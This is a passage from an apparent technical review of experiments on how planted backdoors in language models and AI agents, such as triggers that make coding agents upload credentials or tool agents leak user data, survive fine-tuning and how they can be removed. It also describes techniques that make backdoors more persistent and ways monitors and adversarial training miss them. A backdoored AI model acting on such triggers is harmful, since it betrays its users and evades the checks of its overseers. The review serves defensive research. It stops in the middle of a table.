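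In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the phrase disappeared or became much rarer, then returned later in the same run. The fine-tuning data did not contain the phrase, so the model could not have relearned it from them. The link between tag and phrase must have remained in the weights while the output looked normal. An attack success rate of zero can therefore mean that a backdoor is dormant.

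### Coding agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or browsing the web. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models, so that a particular comment in a program, the trigger, made the agent issue a command to upload a file of credentials. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on successful coding sessions and trained them for another 150 steps with reinforcement learning that rewarded solving programming tasks. Neither stage included the trigger.

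They tested each model on 100 triggered inputs, with the comment either at a random point in the session or at the first possible point. With random placement, attack success was 100 percent before the developer's training. The table shows the success rates after that training.

| Model size | Random placement, after supervised training | Random placement, after reinforcement learning | First placement, after supervised training | First placement, after reinforcement learning |
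|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30B | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Supervised training caused nearly all the damage to the backdoor. Reinforcement learning had no clear effect with random placement, since a change from 7 to 8 percent is one input out of 100. The rise from 6 to 12 percent in the largest model is more noticeable, but Zhan and colleagues could not explain it or say whether it would happen again.

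Small weight updates are enough to explain why reinforcement learning had little effect, without assuming that the backdoor was sheltered. The learning rate was a hundredth of that in the supervised stage, and training ran for a twentieth as many steps. If Adam changes a weight by about the learning rate at each step, a weight that always moved in the same direction could change by 0.15 during the supervised stage but only 0.000075 during reinforcement learning. Such a small change would probably preserve most of the behaviors the network had recently learned, wherever in the network they were stored.

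The supervised figures also depend heavily on how the coding sessions are divided. In an earlier division by Zhan and colleagues, the sets for planting, testing and fine-tuning partly overlapped. Attack success after supervised training was then 40 percent for the 7B model and 49 percent for the 3B model, about six times the 3B figure in the table. The 30B result comes from a badly damaged agent, because planting the backdoor cut that model's success rate on a set of real programming problems from 33.7 to 6.7 percent.

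These losses broadly match other findings on standard backdoors. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* that standard backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning.

### Web and tool agents

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found much greater persistence. Their backdoors made agents leak users' information when a trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output. After the agents were fine-tuned on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the tool agents and 100 percent of the time with the web agents. The web experiment was a demanding test because the clean data came from the same collection used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed.

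Boisvert and colleagues also trained a tool agent with reinforcement learning on 200 tasks that did not contain the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes through the tasks, the agent's success rate on harmless tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 percent, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 percent. They explain that such a reward gives no training signal against the backdoor. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked the data and then finished the task would still have received the full reward.

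Boisvert and colleagues tried to detect such a backdoor with Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, which tracks activity along the top singular directions of a weight change. It detected every triggered case, but it also flagged 97 percent of harmless tool tasks and all harmless web tasks. These false alarms arose because the data Boisvert and colleagues used to define normal activity differed from the tasks the agents later did. Zhong and Raghunathan's false alarm rate, below 1 percent, therefore depends on defining normal activity with data similar to the model's later tasks.

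### Backdoors from pretraining

Fine-tuning can also bring out a backdoor that was barely visible before. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put harmful documents into the pretraining data of three models, then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent. Attack success was low after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format of the tests. It rose once supervised fine-tuning taught them the format, then barely changed during preference training and reinforcement learning.

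Final attack success with a trigger that looks like ordinary text was 13.1 percent for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. With a rare string as the trigger, it was 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 percent for the same three sizes. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through later training.

These figures count an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, so they are not comparable with the single-attempt rates above. A score of 92.7 percent could come from a single-attempt rate as low as 8 percent. The measure still reflects a real risk, because an attacker can often try more than once. At a single-attempt success rate of 7 percent, 50 independent attempts have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

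Souly and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text to see how quickly the backdoor weakened. In one experiment, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps reduced it by a similar amount. A behavior that depended on directions with a wide range of curvatures could decay this way, because training would remove the sharp components early and the flat ones much later. Other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

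Backdoors planted with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data decayed differently during later training, even though all had started with attack success rates of nearly 100 percent. The initial rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much of a backdoor survives.

### Training against the behavior without the trigger

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a planted behavior even if the trigger never appears. To imitate safety training, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on German questions with English answers, without the trigger. This discouraged the planted behavior, which was producing German. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30 percent, and in Pythia, 2,000 reduced it almost to zero.

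In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions also almost stopped this backdoor from working, but it took 100,000 examples. The experiments used different models and behaviors, so their numbers are not exactly comparable, but they suggest that a few examples aimed at the unwanted output can achieve as much as many unrelated ones. The weights that recognize a trigger may be hard to change when the training data doesn't contain it, but fine-tuning may still readily change the weights that produce the output.

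Pirate training probably works similarly. The replicators suspect that the pirate style generalizes to tagged inputs, so the model answers those like a pirate instead of producing the phrase.

### Showing the trigger and guessing at it

The most direct correction is to train the model on the trigger paired with the right response. This worked quickly in the linear model, but none of these experiments tested it on its own, perhaps because a real developer would not know the trigger.

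Researchers know the trigger, so they could include it in the training data as a control. Suppose a backdoor survives 3,000 steps of clean training but disappears within a few dozen steps once the data include the trigger. The missing trigger would then be enough to explain why the backdoor survived clean training, and there would be no reason to think that its weights are hard to train in general. A backdoor that also survived training with the trigger would be much more surprising.

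Adversarial training is meant to remove a backdoor without knowledge of the trigger, by searching for inputs that cause the misbehavior and training the model to behave correctly on them. The search may find only inputs that resemble the trigger, and training on those can make the backdoor more selective. For example, suppose a model scores each input by its resemblance to the trigger and misbehaves when the score is above 0.5. The real trigger scores 1 and a close imitation scores 0.7. If the search finds the imitation, training can raise the threshold to 0.8, which stops the misbehavior on the imitation but not on the real trigger.

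Hubinger and colleagues observed that, in some settings, adversarial training improved the models' recognition of the trigger, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to reveal the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this can create a false impression of safety.

Clean training can have a similar effect. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that resembled their trigger, and some initially made the model switch to German. Further pretraining on clean text soon stopped most of these false activations, while the real trigger lost its effect only slowly.

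Both results are hard to explain by shelter alone. If training makes a model better at distinguishing the trigger from an imitation, it must have changed some of the weights involved in recognizing the trigger, and the backdoor survived those changes.

### Which survivals need a shelter?

Unlike the trigger weight in the linear model, the weights that recognize a trigger phrase in a language model also process ordinary text, so clean training probably changes many of them. The backdoor can still survive these changes, because nothing in the clean data trains the model to remove it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that the relevant weights did not change.

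This explanation fits most of the cases above, including the web and tool agents. It also fits the pretraining backdoors, because the later training taught the models new formats and skills without contradicting the planted association.

One result from Zhan and colleagues looks more like shelter. When they continued fine-tuning the 7B model on the same coding sessions for another 3,100 steps, attack success fell only from 20 to 17 percent. They then trained a model saved near the end of that run on sessions it had not seen, and after another 3,100 steps attack success was 2 percent. In a parallel run on the old sessions, attack success stayed at 16 percent throughout 800 steps.

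The old data may have stopped producing gradients along the directions that mattered, while the new data still produced gradients along some of them. In the small digit classifier studied by Belrose and Scherlis, which directions training left unchanged also depended mainly on the inputs. A simpler possible explanation is that a model makes few errors on sessions it has already seen several times, so all its weights may move less. The new sessions were also failed attempts at their tasks, and the run on them lasted almost four times as long as the parallel run, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of new inputs.

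Another candidate is the most persistent Llama backdoor, found in the 8-billion-weight model trained without reasoning. It survived even when the replicators fine-tuned all the model's weights. When they raised the learning rate further, ordinary fine-tuning still had no effect on the phrase. Pirate training reduced the phrase to about half of triggered inputs, but it also disturbed the network enough to lower the model's math score by more than 20 percent. Corrective gradients might have missed the weights behind the phrase, or a very strong association could have survived large changes to those weights. The replicators did not measure how far these weights moved.

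## Experiments on why some backdoors last

To test whether a backdoor lasts because of where it sits, experimenters have to change how it relates to later training and see whether its survival changes too. Some have tested avoidance, the mechanism behind shelter, by keeping a backdoor out of the weights that ordinary training changes most. Others have planted backdoors whose gradients agree with those of ordinary training. Both kinds lasted longer than plain backdoors, the first because training leaves the backdoor's weights alone, and the second because training changes those weights in ways that keep the backdoor working.

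### Keeping a backdoor out of busy weights

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct test of avoidance. It used federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates in each round. Compromised devices planted a backdoor and then dropped out, so only ordinary updates followed. Ordinary updates concentrate most of their change in a small number of weights. The paper compared a plain backdoor with one that avoided those weights. It defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds before attack success fell below a threshold, usually 50 percent.

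In one next-word prediction task, the plain backdoor lasted 11 rounds and the restricted one lasted 67. The restricted backdoor's advantage tended to be largest where ordinary data overlapped most with the trigger. For example, shortening one trigger to a single common word cut the plain backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 32, but the restricted one's only from 123 to 122.

The restriction helped only when it was mild. In one task, keeping the backdoor out of a small share of the weights raised its lifespan from 44 rounds to as many as 197, but keeping it out of nearly half of them cut the lifespan to 6. Zhang, Panda and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor being harder to learn under a tighter restriction. Weights that ordinary training changes little may therefore be poorly suited to learning a behavior, which makes unwanted behaviors less likely to end up there by themselves.

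Most of the networks were small. The largest was GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights, and its backdoors lasted so well without the restriction that adding it helped little. The experimenters also chose individual weights, not singular vectors or curvature directions, so the results cannot show whether a spectrum would reveal a lasting backdoor.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) applies the same idea to whole layers. It argues that fine-tuning removes backdoors in a network's higher layers but has little effect on those in the first layers.

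### Unchanged weights or tolerance of change?

A restricted backdoor could last because fine-tuning hardly changes its weights, which would count as shelter, or because it keeps working even when they change, which would not. Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured the curvature of the backdoor's own loss right after planting, which helps show how sensitive the backdoor is to weight changes. They estimated the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

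| Task | Backdoor | Lifespan in rounds | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Plain | 116 | 899 | 2,331 |
| Image classification | Restricted | 405 | 210 | 668 |
| Sentiment analysis | Plain | 278 | 0.004 | 0.097 |
| Sentiment analysis | Restricted | 416 | 0.002 | 0.027 |

If the weights move a distance $s$ in a random direction from a minimum, the loss rises on average by

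$$\frac{s^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)}{2N}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. In the image classifier, the same random change would therefore damage the plain backdoor about 3.5 times as much as the restricted one. This is evidence of tolerance. It does not show how far training moved the weights.

If later training acted like a random walk, the squared distance would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so lifespan would be inversely proportional to the trace. The image classifier result fits this well, since the restricted backdoor also lasted 3.5 times as long. But in the sentiment task, the trace fell by a factor of 3.6 and lifespan rose by only half, so the match in the image classifier may be a coincidence.

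Another experiment helps show whether the restricted backdoor lasts because ordinary updates rarely change its weights or because it can withstand changes to them. The server added a little random noise to every weight, including the rarely changed ones. The restricted backdoor's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, and the plain one's from 17 to 13. Zhang, Panda and colleagues explain that the noise affected the plain backdoor less because ordinary updates were already disturbing its weights.

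A rough calculation from these four lifespans assumes that ordinary updates and noise each use up a fixed share of a backdoor's life per round, and that the two shares can be added. A lifespan of 17 rounds then means that ordinary updates use up 1/17, or 5.9 percent, of the backdoor's life per round.

| Backdoor | Used up per round by ordinary updates | Used up per round by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.9% | 1.8% |
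| Restricted | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Noise reaches all weights equally, so the difference in the last column, a factor of about 1.8, measures tolerance. Ordinary updates harmed the restricted backdoor about 4.1 times less than the plain one. Dividing 4.1 by 1.8 leaves a factor of about 2.3 for avoidance to explain. This estimate depends on four numbers from one task, and the noise may also have weakened the backdoors during planting. Still, it suggests that the restricted backdoor lasted longer partly because ordinary training missed its weights, as the shelter hypothesis requires.

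### How orthogonal is orthogonal?

A more general form of avoidance requires only that the backdoor's gradient be orthogonal to that of later training, even if both involve the same weights. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues proved in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor persists under this condition. Under the linear approximation used in the tangent-space argument, triggered outputs do not change if the total weight change during clean training is orthogonal to their gradients. The proof is short because the assumption covers all of later training, not just its start.

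They also taught an image classifier a backdoor and then trained it on clean images alone for 100 passes. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73 to 91 percent, while attack success stayed at 100 percent. The angle between the backdoor and clean gradients was 71 degrees before the clean training and 73 degrees after it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues treat about 70 degrees as orthogonal for deep networks.

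But an angle of 73 degrees has a cosine of about 0.3, far above what chance would produce. By the first-order rule, a positive cosine means that clean training reinforces the backdoor, so the experiment supports agreement as an explanation at least as well as avoidance. The same is true of the 13 kinds of backdoor measured in fully trained networks, where the angles ranged from 43 to 79 degrees.

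Backdoors with smaller angles also tended to resist dedicated removal methods better. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cites this finding as evidence that existing defenses have limited robustness. A backdoor that shares gradients with useful behavior may survive deliberate removal better than one that is separate from it.

### Gradients that agree

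Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) gave an early version of the agreement account in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They used the first-order rule to plant backdoors that conflicted less with the gradients of later fine-tuning, and tested them in text classifiers. At the standard learning rate, even plain backdoors usually survived, leaving little room for improvement. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, reducing the conflict improved survival in five of seven comparisons and worsened it in two. They tested a spam filter only at the standard settings. When they knew the later training data, the same approach gave a spam-filter backdoor that worked less than 1 percent of the time.

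The backdoors survived better when Kurita and colleagues also used rare words, whose weights receive almost no gradient from ordinary text. Combining rare words with reduced conflict gave the best survival in all seven comparisons at the higher learning rate, with success rates between 50 and 100 percent. In the sentiment task, neither method worked as well alone.

Cui and colleagues compared a plain backdoor with one chosen for high gradient cosine similarity. In their smallest language model, both began with a 100 percent attack success rate. After clean fine-tuning, the plain backdoor, which had a similarity of 0.20, fell to 70 percent, while the other, which had a similarity of 0.60, stayed at 100 percent.

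This comparison covers two backdoors in one model, and the first-order rule does not directly explain the result. Both similarities are positive, so the rule would predict that neither backdoor weakens. The mismatch probably arises because Cui and colleagues calculated gradients with respect to the final layer's internal signals, whereas the rule requires gradients with respect to the weights. Two tasks can require similar changes to those signals but conflicting changes to the weights that produce them.

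Their tests on three models include a control, a backdoor tuned to be strong but not to agree with ordinary training. Both the control and the backdoor tuned for agreement started at 100 percent attack success in every model. After clean fine-tuning on the original task, the control's success rate was 91, 4 and 77 percent in the three models, and after further training that added other tasks it was 15, 17 and 29 percent. The backdoor tuned for agreement stayed at 99 or 100 percent throughout. The initial success rate therefore doesn't explain the difference, although the two backdoors may still have differed in strength.

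*BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, derives a bound showing that one step of clean fine-tuning does not reduce attack success if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough. This result extends to a whole training run only if the gradients stay aligned as the weights change.

### Strength as distance, compatibility as speed

In experiments from October 2026, Zhan and colleagues varied backdoor strength and gradient compatibility separately, as far as they could. They measured strength as the negative logarithm of the backdoor's loss, so a stronger backdoor has a lower loss. Among versions of one model with compatibility close to zero, attack success after supervised fine-tuning ranged from 23 percent for the weakest backdoor to as much as 95 percent for the strongest. Among versions with similar strength, the backdoor generally, but not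 always, survived better when compatibility was higher.

A simple calculation shows how the two factors fit together. Suppose the planted output is a single token, and let $m$ be its margin, the logarithm of its odds against all other tokens. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which is close to $e^{-m}$ when $m$ is large. The negative logarithm of the loss is then close to $m$, so strength is approximately the margin. After one ordinary training step with learning rate $\eta$, the first-order rule gives

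$$m' \approx m + \eta\, \lVert \nabla m \rVert\, C$$

where $C$ is gradient compatibility. Strength is the distance the margin has to fall before the backdoor fails, and compatibility sets the speed and direction of its movement. The margin can fall at full speed even while the loss of a very strong backdoor hardly changes.

For example, if each step lowers the margin by 0.005, a backdoor with a margin of 10 takes 2,000 steps to reach even odds, and one with a margin of 15 takes 3,000. After 1,000 steps, the first backdoor still has a margin of 5, so the planted token has a probability of 99.3 percent. A developer who measured only attack success would see almost no change for most of the run and then a sudden drop.

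Zhan and colleagues also refined already backdoored models to increase both factors. The table compares the refined models with models that have plain backdoors, and with a version of the medium-sized model that skipped the part of the refinement meant to increase strength.

| Model size | Backdoor | Initial strength | Initial compatibility | Attack success after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
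| 3B | Plain | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 3B | Refined for both | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% |
| 7B | Plain | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 7B | Refined for both | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% |
| 7B | Refined without strength | 5.5 | +0.006 | 5% |
| 30B | Plain | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |
| 30B | Refined for both | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% |

In the 7B model, strength rose from 10.9 to 14.3, which means the initial loss was about 30 times lower. The version refined without strength did worse than the plain backdoor, even though its initial compatibility was positive rather than negative. Slight initial compatibility is therefore not enough to make a weak backdoor last.

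Compatibility at the start also fails to predict the whole course of training. In the three models refined for both factors, attack success fell to 21, 74 and 37 percent during ordinary training, even though all three began with positive compatibility and the rule therefore predicted that their backdoors would strengthen. This may be because the experimenters measured compatibility on different examples from those used in the later training. Changes in gradient direction or the effects of curvature, which the rule leaves out, could also have weakened the backdoors.

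Zhan and colleagues also tried removing the part that increases compatibility, and the resulting backdoor disappeared completely after the later training. But before that training, the backdoor was already producing the planted behavior on nearly all ordinary inputs, so the training could correct it directly. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effects of the two factors.

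### Where the predictions differ

Avoidance and agreement are compatible under the first-order rule, since orthogonal gradients don't erase the backdoor and agreeing ones reinforce it. But the two accounts predict different results when the later training changes.

| Change in later training | If avoidance explains survival | If agreement explains survival |
|---|---|---|
| More steps on ordinary data | No change, or slow decline if the avoidance is imperfect | No decline, and perhaps strengthening, while the gradients agree |
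| Noise added to every weight | A large loss, because noise reaches the neglected weights | A smaller loss, because training keeps repairing the damage |
| The original task left out | Little effect | Decline, because reinforcement stops |
| Examples that oppose the planted output | Survival, if their gradients also miss the backdoor's weights | Decline, because agreement turns into conflict |

The reported curves give each account some support. The restricted backdoor that kept attack success above 50 percent for 67 rounds continued to decline, as expected if avoidance is imperfect, though its success rate stayed above zero for more than 170 rounds. In a digit-recognition task, a restricted backdoor stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds. The noise experiment also favors avoidance.

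The best evidence for agreement comes from an experiment in which Cui and colleagues trained a model on new tasks. Attack success stayed at 100 percent when they mixed in clean examples from the original task, but fell to 67 percent without them. Avoidance can't easily explain this drop, because removing the clean examples also removes gradients that could have erased the backdoor. However, accuracy on the original task was also lower without the examples (81 percent, compared with 88 percent), so the model may have been forgetting everything related to that task, including the backdoor.

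Longer training has produced less clear results. When Zhan and colleagues kept training the plain 7B backdoor, its decline nearly stopped on familiar sessions but not on new ones. Its gradient conflicted with ordinary training at the start, so initial agreement cannot explain why the decline slowed. The refined 7B backdoor rose from 74 to 76 percent during reinforcement learning, but that stage barely changes the weights, so the result tests neither account. The experimenters would have to continue its supervised training on new data to find out whether 74 percent was a stable level or a point on a slow decline.

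### Other reasons a backdoor might last

A backdoor can also last because later data seldom contain anything related to it. Zhang, Panda and colleagues found that a plain backdoor lasted 943 rounds in an image task with 100 classes, about eight times as long as in a similar task with ten. The restriction helped less in the 100-class task, where it extended the lifespan to 1,723 rounds, not quite double. They attribute the smaller benefit to ordinary devices having less data related to the backdoor. The content of later data can therefore matter more than which weights the backdoor uses.

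A backdoor's strength can also make up for its location. In one next-word task, restricting a backdoor planted for a short period tripled its lifespan, from 18 rounds to 54. After longer planting, which made the backdoor stronger, the restriction extended its lifespan by only about 9 percent, from 159 rounds to 173. In another task, there was still a fourfold difference after longer planting, so strength does not always make up for location.

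Larger training steps can weaken backdoors that otherwise seem likely to survive fine-tuning. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate by a factor of 2.5, the success rate of a backdoor that used both rare words and reduced gradient conflict fell from 100 to 65 percent in the sentiment task. In the expansion behind the first-order rule, this change multiplies the gradient term of each step by 2.5 and the curvature term by 6.25. Backdoors that depend on gradient agreement could therefore fail at high learning rates even when the gradients still agree.

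Nearly all of these experiments used ordinary later training. Corrective training is a harder test for agreement, because examples that penalize the planted output should produce opposing gradients. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models were given a backdoor and then repeated rounds of safety training. Backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after the first round, while those with longer triggers kept high success rates through several rounds.

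According to the survey, adding a short trigger to a harmful request changes a model's internal signals little. Safety examples produce similar signals, so their gradients overwrite the backdoor. A longer trigger might produce signals that safety examples do not, and the backdoor could then depend on weights that safety training seldom changes. That would be the avoidance during corrective fine-tuning that the shelter hypothesis describes. But a longer trigger is also rarer and may be easier for a model to recognize, so rarity or strength could explain the same result.

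## Whether targeted removal succeeds where fine-tuning fails

If a backdoor survives fine-tuning because corrective gradients miss its directions, changing the weights along those directions should remove it with little other damage. Two earlier results fit this prediction. Adding noise to every weight made backdoors fade sooner when they had been kept out of the weights that training updates most, and deleting low-curvature components removed most memorized text. But a large enough change to the weights would also remove a backdoor that survives only because it is strong. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by comparing a change along the neglected directions with an equally large change elsewhere, which a sheltered backdoor should survive. Most of the removal studies lack this control because they aimed to produce clean models.

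### Larger steps along flat directions

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, multiplied the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix $F$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, F^{-1} g$$

Near a minimum, an error $e$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ produces a slope of $\lambda e$. Dividing the slope by $\lambda$ gives a step of $\eta e$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so errors shrink at the same rate in every curved direction. Plain gradient descent took 554 steps to halve the nearly flat weight in the two-feature example, but this rescaling would halve it in one. Rescaling cannot help along an exactly flat direction, because the slope there is zero.

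The method needs only clean data. Karim and colleagues applied it to the last layer of an image classifier, using 1 percent of the training images. The table gives ranges over four backdoors.

| Layers trained | Method | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 90–94% |
| Last only | Plain gradient descent | 94–98% | 87–93% |
| Last only | Natural gradient | 0.4–2.6% | 84–91% |
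| All | Plain gradient descent | 3.8–4.9% | 82–89% |

Plain gradient descent also removed these backdoors once it could change every layer (bottom row), which weakens the support that the two last-layer rows seem to give the shelter hypothesis. Across 13 backdoors, the natural gradient's main advantage over plain fine-tuning of the whole network was that accuracy fell by 3.3 points instead of 6.0.

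After 2,500 passes through the clean images instead of 100, plain training of the last layer had reduced the success rate of three of seven backdoors to below 15 percent, but three others still worked more than 80 percent of the time. A nearly flat direction would make removal slow in this way. After training with Adam, the four backdoors in the table still worked 95 to 98 percent of the time. Adam may have failed because the relevant flat directions were spread over many weights, which it cannot rescale as a group, or because its steps were too small.

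Karim and colleagues offer another explanation, arguing that removal works by reaching a smoother minimum. They found that, on clean data, backdoored networks sit in sharper minima than clean ones. In one network, removal reduced the largest curvature from 574 to below 3, but that value describes only the sharpest direction and does not locate the backdoor. Dividing by a small curvature also lengthens the whole step, so the natural gradient could work equally well on a backdoor that was strong but not sheltered. A comparison with plain gradient steps of the same total length would have been useful. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) later extended the smoother-minimum approach to five kinds of task, including language generation.

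### Moving away from the starting weights

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, Wei, Liu and Zha (2024) first investigated why plain fine-tuning fails. They drew a straight line through weight space from a backdoored image classifier to its fine-tuned version, extended it to twice the distance, and measured the loss on clean images and on the planted behavior along it. At the fine-tuned point, the clean loss had fallen, but the loss on the planted behavior was still low for most of the four backdoors. Slightly farther along the line, the planted behavior's loss rose substantially and attack success dropped, with little harm to clean performance.

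This is evidence against the strictest version of shelter, in which fine-tuning misses the backdoor's directions completely. If it had, moving the weights farther the same way should have left the backdoor intact. Fine-tuning was evidently already moving the weights in a direction that damages the backdoor, but it stopped too soon. Wei, Liu and Zha explain the delay by noting that the weights start near the minimum of the backdoor's loss, where doubling the distance moved roughly quadruples the damage.

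Their method, distance-driven detoxification, pushes the weights as far as the clean data allow:

$$\max_\theta\; \lVert \theta_s - \theta_{s,\text{init}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \leq \epsilon$$

Here $\theta_s$ contains the weights of the linear layers. The method keeps their overall size fixed so that it can't gain distance by scaling them up. In practice, a penalty on clean loss above $\epsilon$ replaces the strict limit. The limit restricts movement only along directions that clean images use, so the method gains distance most easily along flat directions. This makes it a more direct test of shelter than a method that relies on a gradient to move the weights.

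One backdoor uses a trigger blended into the whole image. After plain fine-tuning on 5 percent of the training images, it still worked 96 percent of the time. With the same images, the distance method cut that to 0.2 percent, while accuracy fell from 93.5 to 92.3 percent. Quadrupling the penalty on clean loss, which favors accuracy over distance, left the backdoor working 23 percent of the time. The method needs clean data but not the trigger, and 2,500 computer-generated images worked about as well as real ones. Accuracy falls further with fewer clean images.

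Wei, Liu and Zha also tested backdoors they had trained to lie in flatter minima. In the table, a larger flatness setting means a stronger push towards flatness, and the numbers are attack success rates after each treatment.

| Flatness setting | Fixed patch, plain fine-tuning | Fixed patch, distance method | Blended trigger, plain fine-tuning | Blended trigger, distance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
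| None | 1.5% | 0.7% | 96% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 26% | 0.8% | 72% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.7% | 83% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 71% | 1.2% | 82% | 2.7% |

For the fixed patch, flatness helped the backdoor survive fine-tuning, but the distance method still removed it. The blended trigger shows no such trend. The patch result does not establish shelter, because the flattening took place while the model was learning the backdoor. Flattening probably made the backdoor tolerant of weight changes, as well as reducing the slopes that clean images produce. A large enough change to the weights would defeat either kind of protection, so the distance method should work whether or not the shelter account is true.

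Other work on image models also suggests that distance from the backdoored model matters. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used a little clean data to train a path through weight space between two backdoored models. Most models along the path resisted the triggers, and the method did better overall than fine-tuning or adding random noise to the weights. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that a region of high error separated purified models from the backdoored one, and that a solution farther from the backdoored model was more robust.

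### Deleting a direction from a language model's signals

The most selective removal method for language models edits the weights directly, without training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson tested it in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (October 2026) on two models, Gemma and Qwen, with four billion weights each. They planted three behaviors, each in two versions with different triggers: insulting the user, refusing ordinary requests, and inserting a secret key into code.

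The direction they remove is a pattern in the model's activations, the internal signals that pass from layer to layer. It is not a direction in weight space. To estimate it, they took 100 prompts with and without the trigger, averaged each layer's activations over the responses, and subtracted one average from the other. They then removed the part of the difference that lay along the ordinary average and scaled the result to length one. Call this vector $b$. If a matrix $W$ writes its output into the model's activations, the simplest edit stops it from writing anything along $b$:

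$$W' = W - b\, b^{\top} W$$

On Gemma's insult backdoor, this edit reduced attack success from 100 to 5.5 percent, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses for refusal, so deleting it also weakened refusal.

To protect refusal, Kim and colleagues compared activations when the model refused harmful requests with activations when it complied. The average difference gave one refusal direction, and a singular value decomposition of the variation around it gave three more. Let the columns of $R$ be these four directions, and let $u = b - RR^{\top}b$ be the part of $b$ outside them. The protected edit is

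$$W^{(1)} = W - \frac{u\, (b^{\top} W)}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Suppose the only refusal direction is (1, 0) and the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8). A layer writes the output (3, 4), which has a component of 5 along the backdoor direction. The simple edit subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0, 0), so the refusal signal of 3 disappears. In the protected edit, $u$ is (0, 0.8), and the output becomes (3, −2.25). Its component along the backdoor direction is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, while the refusal signal is still 3. The protected edit changes the output more, by a length of 6.25 instead of 5, and this change grows as the backdoor and refusal directions overlap more.

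The protected edit preserves refusal exactly only if a layer's inputs stay the same, but editing earlier layers changes them. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, they measure how far the refusal signals have drifted and use ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients, to calculate a correction to the feed-forward output matrix. They constrain the correction to write nothing along $b$. On Gemma's insult backdoor, the complete procedure left attack success at 3 percent and reduced the increase in harmful answers from 14 to 5.8 points. The protected edit alone reduced it to 6.7.

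Average attack success across all six backdoors fell from 99.5 to 1.7 percent on Gemma and from 99.1 to 5.0 percent on Qwen. General ability fell by less than 1 percent. The procedure also worked on insult backdoors planted by training every weight, reducing their success rate from 100 percent to 5 and 2 percent.

Kim and colleagues also tested two defenses that do not require the trigger. The first fine-tunes on clean data while keeping activations similar from layer to layer. On Gemma, it reduced average attack success to 5 percent but also reduced general ability by 15 percent. On Qwen, it reduced average attack success only to 63 percent. The second plants artificial backdoors in copies of the model to learn which components to suppress, then fine-tunes on clean data. It left average attack success at 38 percent on Gemma and 28 percent on Qwen. The weight edit did better, but it needs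 the trigger. It blocks the planted output from reaching later layers, which should work whether or not the weights that produce that output are sheltered from ordinary gradients.

### What the overlap with refusal means

The overlap in the next table is the length of the part of $b$ that lies in the span of the four refusal directions. In these models, a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.04. The other columns give attack success across both models and both triggers. "Trigger shown" means fine-tuning on 100 general requests with the trigger inserted and the normal answer kept. Clean fine-tuning used the same requests without the trigger.

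| Planted behavior | Overlap (Gemma, Qwen) | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Trigger shown | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
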